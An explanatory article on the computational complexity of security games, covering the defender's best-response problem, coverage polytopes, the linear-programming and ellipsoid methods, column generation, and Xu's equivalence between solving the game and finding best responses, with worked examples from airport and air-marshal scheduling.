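# The complexity of the defender's best response in security games

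## The game, the defender's allocations and the best-response problem

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has several places to protect and too few guards, and an attacker, who wants to strike one of them. Computer scientists developed it in the late 2000s to schedule police checkpoints, dog patrols and air marshals. An attacker could learn a fixed schedule and strike where there are no guards, so the defender chooses at random among the arrangements of guards that the rules permit. Solving the game means finding the best probabilities for these arrangements.

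Part of this calculation is a smaller problem, called the defender's best-response problem. The task is to find the single arrangement of guards that protects the most value, given the probability of an attack on each place. Depending on which arrangements the rules permit, this can be as easy as sorting a list, or so hard that no known algorithm solves it quickly. The harder it is, the harder the whole game is to solve.

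### Origins in airport and flight security

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use ARMOR, a program that randomises where they set up road checkpoints and which terminals their bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that by January 2009 police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. The airport has eight terminals, and there were roughly 800 possible assignments of the dog patrols. A computer could store a table with a row for each assignment and solve the game with standard methods.

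The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, had a much larger problem. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) counted 27,000 domestic flights and over 2,000 international ones a day. Even 100 targets and 10 guards give 1.7 × 10^13 possible assignments. The paper's solver therefore uses the probability that each target is guarded instead of the probability of each assignment. On random games with 20 targets and 5 guards, the solver behind the Los Angeles system took 4.68 minutes on average, and the new one took 0.002 seconds. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) credits the 2009 paper with introducing security games.

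The new method was fast on test games, but that does not guarantee speed in the worst case. It was a mixed-integer program, an optimisation with some yes-or-no variables, and no known method solves all such programs quickly. When guards had complicated schedules, it could also return probabilities that no real roster could produce. How hard the problem was remained open until Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, found fast algorithms for some variants and proved others hard. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, later tied the difficulty of all such games to the best-response problem. The notation below is mostly Xu's.

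### Targets, allocations and payoffs

A security game has n targets, numbered from 1 to n, such as terminals, flights or ferries, that the attacker may attack and the defender may protect. The defender has k resources, each a unit of protection such as a guard, a patrol boat or an air marshal. An allocation is the set of targets covered by one feasible use of all the resources. It can be written as a list e of n zeros and ones, with a 1 in position i if the allocation covers target i. For example, with five targets and guards at the second and fifth, e = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

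E is the collection, or set system, of all allowed allocations. If any of the k guards can protect any target, E contains every choice of k targets out of n. Real rules are usually stricter. For example, a marshal who flies out must also fly back, and a boat can travel only a limited distance in an hour.

Each target i has four payoffs. If the attacker strikes it while a guard covers it, the defender receives r_i and the attacker receives ζ_i (zeta). If no guard covers it, the defender receives c_i and the attacker receives ρ_i (rho). Any of these may be negative. The only requirements are that r_i > c_i and ρ_i > ζ_i, so covering an attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

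Kiekintveld and colleagues give an example of a target with r = 5 and c = −20 for the defender, and ζ = −10 and ρ = 30 for the attacker. If a guard is there half the time, an attack brings the defender 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5 on average, and brings the attacker 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 = 10.

A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, which here means r_i = −ζ_i and c_i = −ρ_i for every target. Ticket inspection on a metro fits this well, as Xu notes, since a fare dodger's fine is the inspector's gain and the unpaid fare is the inspector's loss. Terrorism fits less well because, as Jain and colleagues observe, an attacker whom the police catch may still get publicity from the attempt.

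The model makes some simplifying assumptions. The attacker strikes one target, and the payoffs depend only on which target that is and whether a guard covers it. If the attack comes at terminal 1, for example, it makes no difference whether the idle guard was at terminal 2 or terminal 3. A second guard at the same target adds nothing, and cover is always effective. Xu remarks that imperfect cover is easy to add, and that a dummy target can represent an attacker who chooses not to attack.

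### Why coverage probabilities are enough

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, in which the defender uses allocation e with probability p_e. The obvious way to find the best one is to give every allocation its own variable. With k interchangeable guards and n targets, there are "n choose k" allocations. For 20 targets and 5 guards that is 15,504, which is still manageable. For 100 targets and 10 guards, as in the air marshal example, it is 1.7 × 10^13, which is too many to list in a table. The survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) cites a model of airport passenger screening in which the defender has more than 10^33 options.

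The list is unnecessary for working out payoffs, because most of what it records has no effect on them. If the defender plays allocation e and the attacker strikes target i, the defender receives

r_i e_i + c_i (1 − e_i),

which is r_i when e_i = 1 and c_i when e_i = 0. Now let the defender draw e at random. The numbers r_i and c_i stay the same whichever allocation comes up, so averaging over the draw changes only e_i, and the average of e_i is the total probability of all the allocations that cover target i. Call that probability x_i. If the attacker also randomises and strikes target i with probability y_i, the two expected payoffs are

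U_d(x, y) = Σ_i y_i [ r_i x_i + c_i (1 − x_i) ] for the defender, and

U_a(x, y) = Σ_i y_i [ ζ_i x_i + ρ_i (1 − x_i) ] for the attacker.

The probabilities p_e no longer appear, leaving only the vector x = (x_1, ..., x_n) of coverage probabilities, which has n numbers instead of "n choose k". With four targets and two guards, for example, one defender might toss a coin between guarding targets 1 and 2 and guarding targets 3 and 4, while another tosses a coin between guarding 1 and 3 and guarding 2 and 4. Their rosters differ, but both defenders have x = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), so an attack on any single target is equally likely to meet a guard in either case.

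However, not every vector x of coverage probabilities is implementable, meaning that some mixed strategy over allowed allocations produces it. The implementable vectors form a polytope P, a shape with flat faces, whose corners are exactly the allocations in E. With one guard and three targets, P is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each mixed strategy gives a point in this triangle.

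When each guard can protect any target, Kiekintveld and colleagues showed that a vector is implementable whenever each x_i lies between 0 and 1 and the entries add up to k. Two inequalities per target and one equation therefore describe P, even though it can have a very large number of corners.

This can fail when rules restrict the allocations. One of their examples has a single guard, three targets and two permitted tours, which cover targets 1 and 2 and targets 2 and 3. The defender cannot cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each and never cover 2, because every tour passes through 2. Choosing each tour with probability 1/2 gives (1/2, 1, 1/2), and P is the line segment from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1). If the rules let the guard skip stops, (1/2, 0, 1/2) would be possible. A set system is subset-closed if every subset of an allowed allocation is also allowed.

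### The defender's best-response problem

Suppose that the attack probabilities y are fixed and known. Collecting the terms of U_d that contain x gives

U_d(x, y) = Σ_i x_i y_i (r_i − c_i) + Σ_i y_i c_i.

The second sum is what the defender would get with no guards at all, and no decision about guards can change it. In the first sum, each target contributes its coverage probability times a fixed number,

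w_i = y_i (r_i − c_i).

This weight is the probability of an attack on target i multiplied by the difference that cover would make there. It is never negative, since r_i is greater than c_i. The defender wants to cover as much total weight as possible. Randomising does not help, because the expected weight covered by a mixture of allocations is an average of the weights they cover individually, so some single allocation does at least as well. In the full game the defender randomises because the attacker reacts, but here the attacker does not. The defender best-response (DBR) problem is therefore to find, given non-negative weights w, an allocation e in E that maximises w·e = Σ_i w_i e_i.

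Any non-negative weight vector w that is not all zeros can arise from some attacker. Dividing each w_i by r_i − c_i and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives attack probabilities for which the weights are proportional to w. An algorithm that handles every possible attacker must therefore handle every non-negative w, so the DBR is a combinatorial optimisation problem in which the game's payoffs enter only through the weights. The only other part of the problem that depends on the application is the set system E. Xu therefore speaks of security games "over E", meaning all the games that share one set system while their payoffs vary freely.

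If guards can stand anywhere, the solution is to put them on the k targets with the largest weights. For 100 targets this requires sorting only 100 numbers, even though E has 1.7 × 10^13 members, so a huge E does not by itself make the problem hard. Difficulties arise when the choices interfere with one another. If each guard can protect only certain targets, the defender has to match guards to targets, and sending a guard to the heaviest one may leave nobody able to cover the second heaviest. If a marshal's tour covers several flights and tours overlap, the value of one tour depends on which others are already in use.

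### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and reductions

In complexity theory, an algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as n² or n³. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* treats this as the standard for feasible computation and contrasts it with exponential growth, which is typical of searching through all the possibilities. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. In security games, running time is measured against n, the number of targets, rather than the size of E. The input describes E by rules, such as the number of guards and the tours each can make, because the full list would be too long to write out.

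The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether some allowed allocation protects a total weight of at least W is normally in NP, because a given allocation can be checked by adding up its weights and comparing it against the rules, although finding one may be harder.

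A reduction from problem A to problem B is a method for solving A using any algorithm for B. If the reduction takes polynomial time, B is at least as hard as A, because a polynomial-time algorithm for B yields one for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard version of the DBR would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

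Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but the conjecture is still open. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs in November 2026 of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have regarded as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. If P ≠ NP, a hardness result for a security game rules out any method that is both exact and fast on every instance. This is a worst-case result, so a computer may still solve many instances of an NP-hard DBR in a second.

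### Three notions of equilibrium

The defender's best response (DBR) problem takes the attacker's behaviour as given. In the full game, each side's best choice depends on the other's, so game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that takes this dependence into account. Research on security games uses three versions of equilibrium, which differ in what the attacker knows and whether the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

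In the minimax equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the defender chooses the x in P that maximizes the worst-case payoff, which is the smallest of the numbers r_i x_i + c_i (1 − x_i). The attacker chooses the y that minimizes the defender's best possible payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both payoffs equal the same number, the value of the game.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the defender first commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker learns the coverage probabilities x, for example by watching an airport for several weeks, but not where the guards will be on the day of the attack. The attacker then strikes a target i with the highest expected payoff ζ_i x_i + ρ_i (1 − x_i), breaking ties in the defender's favour. The defender chooses x in P to maximize their own expected payoff given this response.

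Breaking ties in the defender's favor ensures that a best commitment exists, as a small inspection game in Kroer (2022), *Lecture Note 16*, shows. An inspector decides whether to inspect, and a second party decides whether to cheat. If the second party cheats undetected, it gains 1 and the inspector loses 10. If it is caught, it loses 9 and the inspector loses 6. An inspector who inspects and finds no cheating loses 1, and if nobody cheats or inspects, both get 0. At an inspection rate of exactly 1/10, cheating brings 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as not cheating. With the tie broken in the inspector's favor, the second party does not cheat and the inspector loses 1/10 on average. Without the rule, the inspector has to inspect more than a tenth of the time to deter cheating. No best rate exists, because a slightly lower rate above 1/10 is always better, but the inspector can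 still bring the average loss as close to 1/10 as desired.

In a Nash equilibrium, the two sides choose at the same time, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. For a security game, this means that x is a best response to y, and so solves the DBR with the weights that y produces, while y puts probability only on the targets that are most attractive given x. In the only Nash equilibrium of Kroer's inspection game, the inspector inspects a tenth of the time, as before, but the other party now cheats a fifth of the time and the inspector's average loss is 2. Being able to commit cuts that loss by a factor of twenty. Commitment never makes the leader worse off if mixed strategies are allowed, because the leader can always commit to the Nash strategy and do at least as well.

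The choice of version depends on what the attacker can see. Commitment describes uniformed patrols fairly well, since anyone can watch them. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, consider the simultaneous version the better model when officers are undercover or attackers find surveillance too costly. In zero-sum games, the defender's minimax, Stackelberg and Nash strategies are the same, so the choice makes no difference to the defender.

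None of this guarantees that anyone can compute an equilibrium. For a game written as a table, there has been a polynomial-time method for the Stackelberg version since 2006. For each target, it finds the best commitment that makes the attacker prefer that target, then it keeps the best of the results. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr start from this method. Each step is a linear program, an optimisation with only linear terms, with one variable for every allocation. The running time is polynomial in the size of the table, but the table is exponential in the number of guards.

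### One guard and three targets

A game with one guard and three targets is small enough to solve by hand. The defender loses 6, 3 or 1 if target 1, 2 or 3 is attacked while unguarded, and nothing if the attacked target is guarded, so r = (0, 0, 0) and c = (−6, −3, −1). The attacker gains what the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum.

Some plausible strategies do badly. A guard who always stands at target 1 sends the attacker to target 2, for a loss of 3. A guard who visits all three targets equally often leaves target 1 open two thirds of the time, for an expected loss of 4 there. Weighting the visits by value, at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, reduces the expected loss to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Jain and colleagues criticise equal visits for ignoring the differences between targets, and fixed weights for ignoring an attacker who adapts.

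The optimum is the smallest v for which the defender has enough cover to hold the expected loss at every target to at most v. At target 1, (1 − x_1) × 6 must be at most v, so x_1 must be at least 1 − v/6. Similarly, x_2 must be at least 1 − v/3. Target 3 needs no cover as long as v is at least 1. The minimum values of x_1 and x_2 add up to 2 − v/2, and a single guard supplies at most 1, so v cannot go below 2. At v = 2 the coverage probabilities are (2/3, 1/3, 0). Kiekintveld and colleagues used the same idea in a fast algorithm for unrestricted guards, which adds targets one at a time, starting with the most attractive, and keeps the attacker indifferent among those already added.

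The attacker's side of the equilibrium is (1/3, 2/3, 0).

| Target | Loss if unguarded | Coverage x_i | Expected loss if attacked | Attack probability y_i | Weight w_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 × 6 = 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 6 = 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 × 3 = 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |

Against this coverage, the attacker gets 2 from target 1 or target 2 and 1 from target 3, so the defender loses at most 2. Against these attack probabilities, a defender with no guard would lose 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 4 on average. The weights are (2, 2, 0), so the guard saves 2 at target 1 or target 2 and nothing at target 3, and the defender loses at least 2 wherever the guard is placed. Both strategies are therefore optimal, and the value of the game to the defender is −2.

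The attacker's probabilities must give the two targets equal weights, so that the guard has no better place to be. Since an attack on the more valuable target does more damage, the attacker goes for the less valuable one twice as often. If the attacks favoured target 1, its weight would exceed that of target 2, and the guard would do best to stand there permanently.

The second half of the check was a DBR problem, to find the best place for the guard given the weights (2, 2, 0). Solving it for this one set of attack probabilities proved that none of the defender's infinitely many mixed strategies could guarantee an expected loss below 2.

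## From a best-response algorithm to the defender's optimal mixed strategy

In the three-target game, a single DBR calculation confirmed that a strategy was optimal. Repeated DBR calculations can find an optimal strategy in any zero-sum security game. The method calls an algorithm for the DBR, known as a best-response oracle, as a subroutine. If the oracle runs in polynomial time, so does the whole method, however large E is. Only the oracle has to handle the rules about who can guard what.

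When guards can stand anywhere, a short list of inequalities describes P, so this method is unnecessary. It becomes useful when the rules for assigning guards make P complicated but leave the best response easy to compute. Korzhyk and colleagues used it for identical guards who each cover a pair of targets. The obvious short linear program for that case can return coverage probabilities that no mix of rosters produces, but a standard matching algorithm still finds the best response.

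### The defender's linear program

The defender wants the largest number u such that an attack on any target gives an expected payoff of at least u. With one variable p_e for the probability of each allocation, this is a linear program:

maximise u

subject to

- r_i x_i + c_i (1 − x_i) ≥ u for every target i,
- x_i = Σ_e p_e e_i for every target i,
- Σ_e p_e = 1, and p_e ≥ 0 for every allocation e in E.

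The first line of constraints ensures that the defender's expected utility is at least u whichever target is attacked. The other two lines ensure that x is implementable. With 100 targets and 10 unrestricted guards, the program has trillions of variables but only 201 constraints, not counting the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative.

### The attacker's linear program

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original and one constraint for each variable. Here the dual is the attacker's problem. The attacker chooses probabilities y to make the defender's best payoff as small as possible. For a given y, the defender gets Σ_i c_i y_i without any guards, plus the weight that the best allocation saves. If t stands for an upper limit on the weight any allocation can save, the attacker's program is:

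minimise Σ_i c_i y_i + t

subject to

- w·e ≤ t for every allocation e in E, where w_i = y_i (r_i − c_i),
- Σ_i y_i = 1, and y_i ≥ 0 for every target i.

There are now only n + 1 variables, y_1 to y_n and t, but there is a constraint for every allocation.

Any y and t that satisfy these constraints give an upper bound on the payoff the defender can guarantee. Suppose the defender uses coverage probabilities x. The worst payoff over all targets is at most the average payoff under y, which is Σ_i c_i y_i + w·x. Since x is a mixture of allocations and none of them saves more than t, this average is at most Σ_i c_i y_i + t. By linear programming duality, the lowest such bound equals the highest u the defender can guarantee, which is von Neumann's minimax theorem applied to security games.

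In the three-target game, where the defender loses 6, 3 or 1 if target 1, 2 or 3 is attacked unguarded, the attacker minimises t − 6y_1 − 3y_2 − y_3 subject to 6y_1 ≤ t, 3y_2 ≤ t and y_3 ≤ t. The solution is y = (1/3, 2/3, 0) with t = 2. Its value is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, the same as the value found earlier by hand.

### One best-response call checks every constraint

Suppose we want to check whether given values of y and t satisfy the attacker's program. Checking that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1 takes about n steps. We must also check the constraints w·e ≤ t, and there may be trillions of them. They all hold exactly when the largest value of w·e is at most t, and finding the allocation with the largest w·e is the DBR problem.

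The check therefore takes one call to the oracle. The program computes the weights w from y, passes them to the oracle and gets back an allocation e*. If w·e* ≤ t, every constraint holds. If w·e* > t, the program has found a violated constraint, the one for e*. In the three-target game, take y = (1/2, 1/2, 0) and t = 2. The weights are (3, 3/2, 0), and the oracle returns the allocation that covers target 1, which saves 3. Since 3 is more than 2, the proposal violates the constraint 6y_1 ≤ t.

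### Separation and the ellipsoid method

If a linear program could be solved using only such checks, the size of E would not matter. *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization* (Grotschel, Lovasz and Schrijver, 1981) gives the general result, which relates two problems for a convex region K, such as the set of points that satisfy a system of linear inequalities. The optimisation problem is to find the point of K that maximises a given linear function. The separation problem is to decide whether a given point lies in K and, if it does not, to find a linear inequality that holds throughout K and fails at that point. The paper proves that a class of convex regions has a polynomial-time algorithm for one problem if and only if it has one for the other.

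The equivalence is surprising because either task can look harder than the other, depending on how K is described. If K is given as a list of inequalities, separation only requires substituting the point into each one, while optimisation requires solving a general linear program. If K is given as a list of corners, optimisation only requires evaluating the function at each corner, and separation is the harder task.

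The attacker's program is a case where separation is easy whenever the DBR is. Xu therefore gets half of the equivalence between games and best responses from the theorem almost immediately: a polynomial-time DBR algorithm yields a polynomial-time algorithm for the minimax equilibrium. (Xu also proved the converse, which takes more work.)

The theorem requires K to be bounded and to contain a small ball whose position and radius are known. Grotschel and colleagues showed that without such a ball, no algorithm can solve the optimisation problem from separation answers alone. The attacker's program meets both conditions after two small changes. Since the attack probabilities add up to 1, we can replace the last one with 1 minus the sum of the others, which leaves n variables. We can also cap t at, say, twice the largest r_i − c_i, because no optimal solution needs a larger value.

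The theorem relies on the ellipsoid method, which Leonid Khachiyan used in 1979, building on earlier work by Naum Shor, to give the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming. The method starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain the feasible region, which is the set of points that satisfy all the constraints. It then tests the ellipsoid's centre with the separation algorithm.

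If the centre violates a constraint, the method uses that constraint to discard half of the ellipsoid. In the example above, where the centre is y = (1/2, 1/2, 0) and t = 2, the quantity 6y_1 − t equals 1 at the centre and is at most 0 at every feasible point. The method cuts along the plane 6y_1 − t = 1, which passes through the centre, and discards the side where the quantity is larger. That side contains no feasible points. If the centre satisfies all the constraints, the method records it as a candidate, cuts along the plane where the attacker's objective has the same value as at the centre, and discards the side with worse values. In both cases it then finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half and tests the new centre.

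The new ellipsoid is always smaller than the old one. According to *Lecture notes on the ellipsoid algorithm*, a cut in n dimensions multiplies the volume by less than e^(−1/(2(n+1))). For n = 100, that guarantees a reduction of only about half a per cent, and halving the volume can take 140 cuts. But the volume shrinks exponentially, and the number of cuts needed depends only on n and the number of digits in the payoffs, which determine how small the ellipsoid has to become. The number of constraints does not affect this, so a game with trillions of allocations needs no more cuts than a game with a thousand, if the number of targets and the size of the payoffs are the same.

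The cuts lead to a point very close to the optimum. The corners of the feasible region have fractional coordinates whose denominators have a known limit, so rounding a close enough approximation gives the exact optimum. This works because each extra digit of accuracy requires only a limited number of further cuts. Grotschel and colleagues note that earlier approximation methods for linear programming converged much more slowly, so rounding could not give an exact answer in polynomial time.

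### Recovering the defender's probabilities

At this point the algorithm has computed the value of the game and the attacker's optimal y, but the defender needs probabilities over allocations. The allocations the oracle returned earlier are enough to compute them.

*Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) sets out the procedure for any zero-sum game in which one side has n strategies and the other may have exponentially many. In one example, one player hides an object in one of n boxes, each with a search cost, and the other chooses an order in which to open them. With 20 boxes there are 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but the searcher's best response is simply to open the boxes in decreasing order of the probability that the object is there divided by the search cost.

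For a security game, the algorithm lists every allocation that the oracle returned as a violated constraint. Each call adds at most one allocation, so the list has polynomial length. The algorithm then solves the defender's linear program with variables for only the listed allocations. This restricted program is small enough for an ordinary solver.

The ellipsoid method cut the region only with constraints from the list and a few simple ones, such as y_i ≥ 0. If E had contained only the listed allocations, the same cuts would have been valid and ruled out the same points. So the attacker's program has the same optimal value with these constraints alone as with all of them. By duality, the defender can guarantee the same value using only the listed allocations as using all of E.

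The final mixture can be smaller still. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of a polytope in n dimensions is a mixture of at most n + 1 of its corners. The corners of P are the allocations in E, so n + 1 allocations can produce any implementable coverage probabilities. For 100 targets and 10 guards, that is 101 allocations out of 1.7 × 10^13.

Grotschel and colleagues use a construction that shows why n + 1 corners are enough. It starts at any corner and follows a straight line through the desired point until the line leaves the polytope. The desired point is a mixture of the corner and the exit point. The exit point lies on a face of lower dimension, where the same step is repeated. After at most n steps, the exit point is itself a corner.

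With one guard and three targets, suppose the desired coverage is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The line from the corner (1, 0, 0) through this point leaves the triangle at (0, 2/3, 1/3), and the desired coverage is halfway between the corner and the exit point. The exit point lies on the edge between "cover 2" and "cover 3", and is two thirds of the first plus one third of the second. So the guard covers target 1 with probability 1/2, target 2 with probability 1/3 and target 3 with probability 1/6.

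An optimal strategy needs at most n allocations, one fewer than the general limit. If x were strictly inside P, the defender could raise the coverage of every target at once and guarantee a higher payoff. An optimal x therefore lies on the surface of P, where the faces have at most n − 1 dimensions. When each guard protects a single target, the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition is a more direct way to turn the probabilities into a roster.

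### Column generation

In practice, people usually solve patrol problems with column generation rather than the ellipsoid method. Both methods use the same oracle but query it differently. Column generation solves a small version of the game in which the defender may use only a few allocations, then queries the oracle to check whether any other allocation would help. The method gets its name because each new allocation is a new column when the linear program is written as a table. In the attacker's program, each new allocation is a new constraint, so Korzhyk and colleagues call the process constraint generation.

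The algorithm keeps a list F of allocations and works as follows.

1. Put any allowed allocation in F.
2. Solve the game in which the defender may use only the allocations in F. This gives the defender's probabilities, the attacker's probabilities y, and t, the largest weight that any allocation in F saves against y.
3. Compute the weights w from y and call the oracle to find the allocation e* in E with the largest w·e*.
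4. If w·e* ≤ t, stop. The probabilities from step 2 are optimal for the full game.
5. Otherwise add e* to F and return to step 2.

The stopping rule is correct by the ceiling argument above. When no allocation in E saves more than t, y and t satisfy every constraint of the attacker's program, including those for allocations outside F. They therefore give a ceiling on what the defender can get in the full game. The defender already guarantees that much with F, so neither side can do better. The algorithm eventually stops because E is finite and each round either stops or adds a new allocation to F.

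The run also gives two bounds on the value of the game. The payoff from step 2 is a lower bound, since the defender can guarantee it with allocations already in F. Σ_i c_i y_i + w·e* is an upper bound, since it is the most the defender can get against y. A user who accepts a payoff within 1 per cent of the best possible can stop once the gap between the bounds is small enough. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) monitor the gap in this way in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*.

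On the three-target game, starting with "cover 1", the run takes two rounds.

| Round | Allocations in F | Defender's probabilities | Defender's loss | Attack probabilities y | Weights w | t | Largest weight the oracle finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cover 1 | 1 | 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 3, from "cover 2" |
| 2 | cover 1, cover 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 2, no improvement |

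In the first round the guard always stands at target 1, so the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender loses 3. Against this attack, covering target 2 saves 3 and covering target 1 saves nothing, so the oracle returns "cover 2". The defender's payoff in the full game therefore lies between −3 and −3 + 3 = 0.

In the second round the defender can mix the two allocations, and the solution is the one found earlier by hand, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and a loss of 2. The oracle finds no allocation that saves more than t = 2, so the lower and upper bounds on the defender's utility are both −2 and the run stops.

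The algorithm never added "cover 3" to the list. This saves almost nothing in such a small game, but in a game with trillions of allocations, nearly all of them can stay off the list. The starting point affects the number of rounds. If the run begins with "cover 3", the attacker strikes target 1 and the oracle adds "cover 1". The attacker then moves to target 2, and the oracle adds "cover 2". The third round gives the same strategy as before, with probability 0 on "cover 3".

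McMahan and colleagues developed the algorithm for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places cameras to watch it. They call it the Single Oracle algorithm because only one player needs an oracle. They also introduced the Double Oracle algorithm for games in which both players have too many strategies to list. Both players start with short lists of strategies and add best responses to them. In a security game the attacker has only n strategies and can find the best one by comparing n numbers, so the Single Oracle algorithm is enough.

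### Guarantees and speed in practice

The ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time but is slow. Hellerstein and colleagues call it "extremely slow" and include their version "for theoretical interest only". Grotschel and colleagues wanted to establish which problems have polynomial-time algorithms, and so where a search for practical ones might succeed. They did not mean the method to compete with specialised algorithms. Interior-point methods for linear programming are polynomial and fast, but the standard versions work with the full list of constraints, which is too long here.

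Column generation lacks the ellipsoid method's polynomial-time guarantee but tends to work better in practice. In *Solving Zero-Sum Security Games in Discretized Spatio-Temporal Domains*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2014) studied patrol boats that protect moving ferries. They used the ellipsoid method to prove that some versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Their experiments used column generation instead, because the ellipsoid method is often numerically unstable and performs poorly in practice. They warn that column generation can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but it was efficient in their tests.

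In their robot experiments, McMahan and colleagues divided a floor plan into grids of between 54 × 45 and 269 × 226 cells and allowed the opponent between 16 and 328 camera positions. Double Oracle finished in 14 to 47 rounds, although the number of possible paths was enormous. On a grid of 135 × 113 cells with 92 camera positions, it took 18.3 seconds, while a standard solver took 8,713 seconds to solve a single compact linear program. Memory shortages slowed the standard solver on the larger problems, but it was also much slower on the small ones. The one-sided algorithm was slower than Double Oracle on every problem but still much faster than the standard solver.

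The best-response calls, which used Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, took at least 90 per cent of the running time in these experiments, so a faster best-response oracle would have sped up almost the whole calculation. If the DBR is NP-hard, column generation still works with an exact oracle, but each round may take exponential time.

Good results on test problems do not bound the number of rounds in the worst case. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the two-sided algorithm can need exponentially many rounds in two broad classes of games: extensive-form games, in which players move in turn, and partially observable stochastic games, in which the situation changes over time and players see only part of it. The exact results depend on how the algorithm chooses between equally good strategies. The lower bounds do not directly apply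 to column generation in security games with n targets, which are a much narrower class. For an arbitrary set system E, however, the termination argument bounds the number of rounds only by the number of members of E.

Another simple method finds an approximate answer in a guaranteed number of rounds. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed it in the 1990s, and Hellerstein and colleagues adapted it to games with best-response oracles. In a security game, the algorithm starts by giving every target the same probability of attack. In each round, the oracle finds the defender's best allocation against the current probabilities, and the algorithm then shifts some probability towards the targets where an attack would do the defender most harm under that allocation. After enough rounds, choosing at random among all the allocations the oracle returned is a nearly optimal mixed strategy for the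 defender.

With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Freund and Schapire's version comes within ε of the value of the game after a number of rounds proportional to ln n / ε², where n is the number of targets. Adding targets increases the number of rounds only slightly, but each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies it by a hundred. Hellerstein and colleagues changed the update rule so that the error is a percentage of the game's value instead of a fixed amount, which is a stronger guarantee when the value is small.

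## Why solving the game is as hard as finding best responses

Xu proved that, for any set system E, a polynomial-time algorithm for the minimax equilibrium of zero-sum games over E exists if and only if one exists for the DBR over E. The ellipsoid argument proves the "if" direction. The "only if" direction turns a polynomial-time algorithm for the games into one for the DBR. So when the DBR is NP-hard, no method can find the equilibrium in polynomial time unless P = NP, even if it never computes a best response.

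### Why researchers hoped to avoid the best response

An algorithm for the DBR must handle every possible list of weights, whereas an algorithm for the game only has to maximise the smallest of n payoffs. The theorem of Grotschel and colleagues is not enough to turn an algorithm for the game into one for the DBR, because it equates separation with the ability to maximise every linear function over a region. An algorithm that maximises one objective may not be able to maximise the others.

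Security games are also unusually simple among zero-sum games with huge strategy sets. The attacker has only n options, so the attacker's mixed strategies form a simplex, the set of lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The defender's payoff matrix is diagonal, so a target's coverage affects the payoff only in combination with the probability of an attack on that target. Researchers had used this structure to work on the games directly, with extensions of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem and techniques from convex and non-convex optimisation.

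In 2014, Xu and colleagues showed that if patrol boats have limited acceleration, the DBR is NP-hard, and so is separation for the game's linear program. They warned that solving the game might still be easy, and that their result ruled out only the most natural way of proving it. Two years later, the equivalence theorem showed that computing the minimax equilibrium of these boat games is NP-hard too.

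### Adding the subsets of allowed allocations

The proof uses the game algorithm to test whether a given vector of coverage probabilities lies in a certain region, and then uses many such tests to find a best response. Because extra cover never hurts the defender, solving a game can at best show whether the defender can cover every target at least as often as the vector requires. It therefore cannot test for membership of P, the polytope of implementable vectors, which would be the natural region to choose.

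The earlier example of a guard with two permitted tours shows the problem. One tour covers targets 1 and 2, and the other covers targets 2 and 3. The defender can achieve (1/2, 1, 1/2) but not (1/2, 0, 1/2). Whatever the payoffs, the extra cover at target 2 never makes the defender worse off, so solving a game cannot show that the smaller vector is unachievable.

Xu fixes this by enlarging the set system E to E⁺, which contains every allowed allocation and all of its subsets. In the tour example, E has two members and E⁺ has six: the two tours, the three single targets and the empty set. Some members of E⁺ may be impossible in practice, such as an air marshal's outbound flight without the return, but they are harmless because no one will have to carry them out. With non-negative weights, a subset never weighs more than the allocation it came from, so the largest weight is the same in E⁺ as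 in E.

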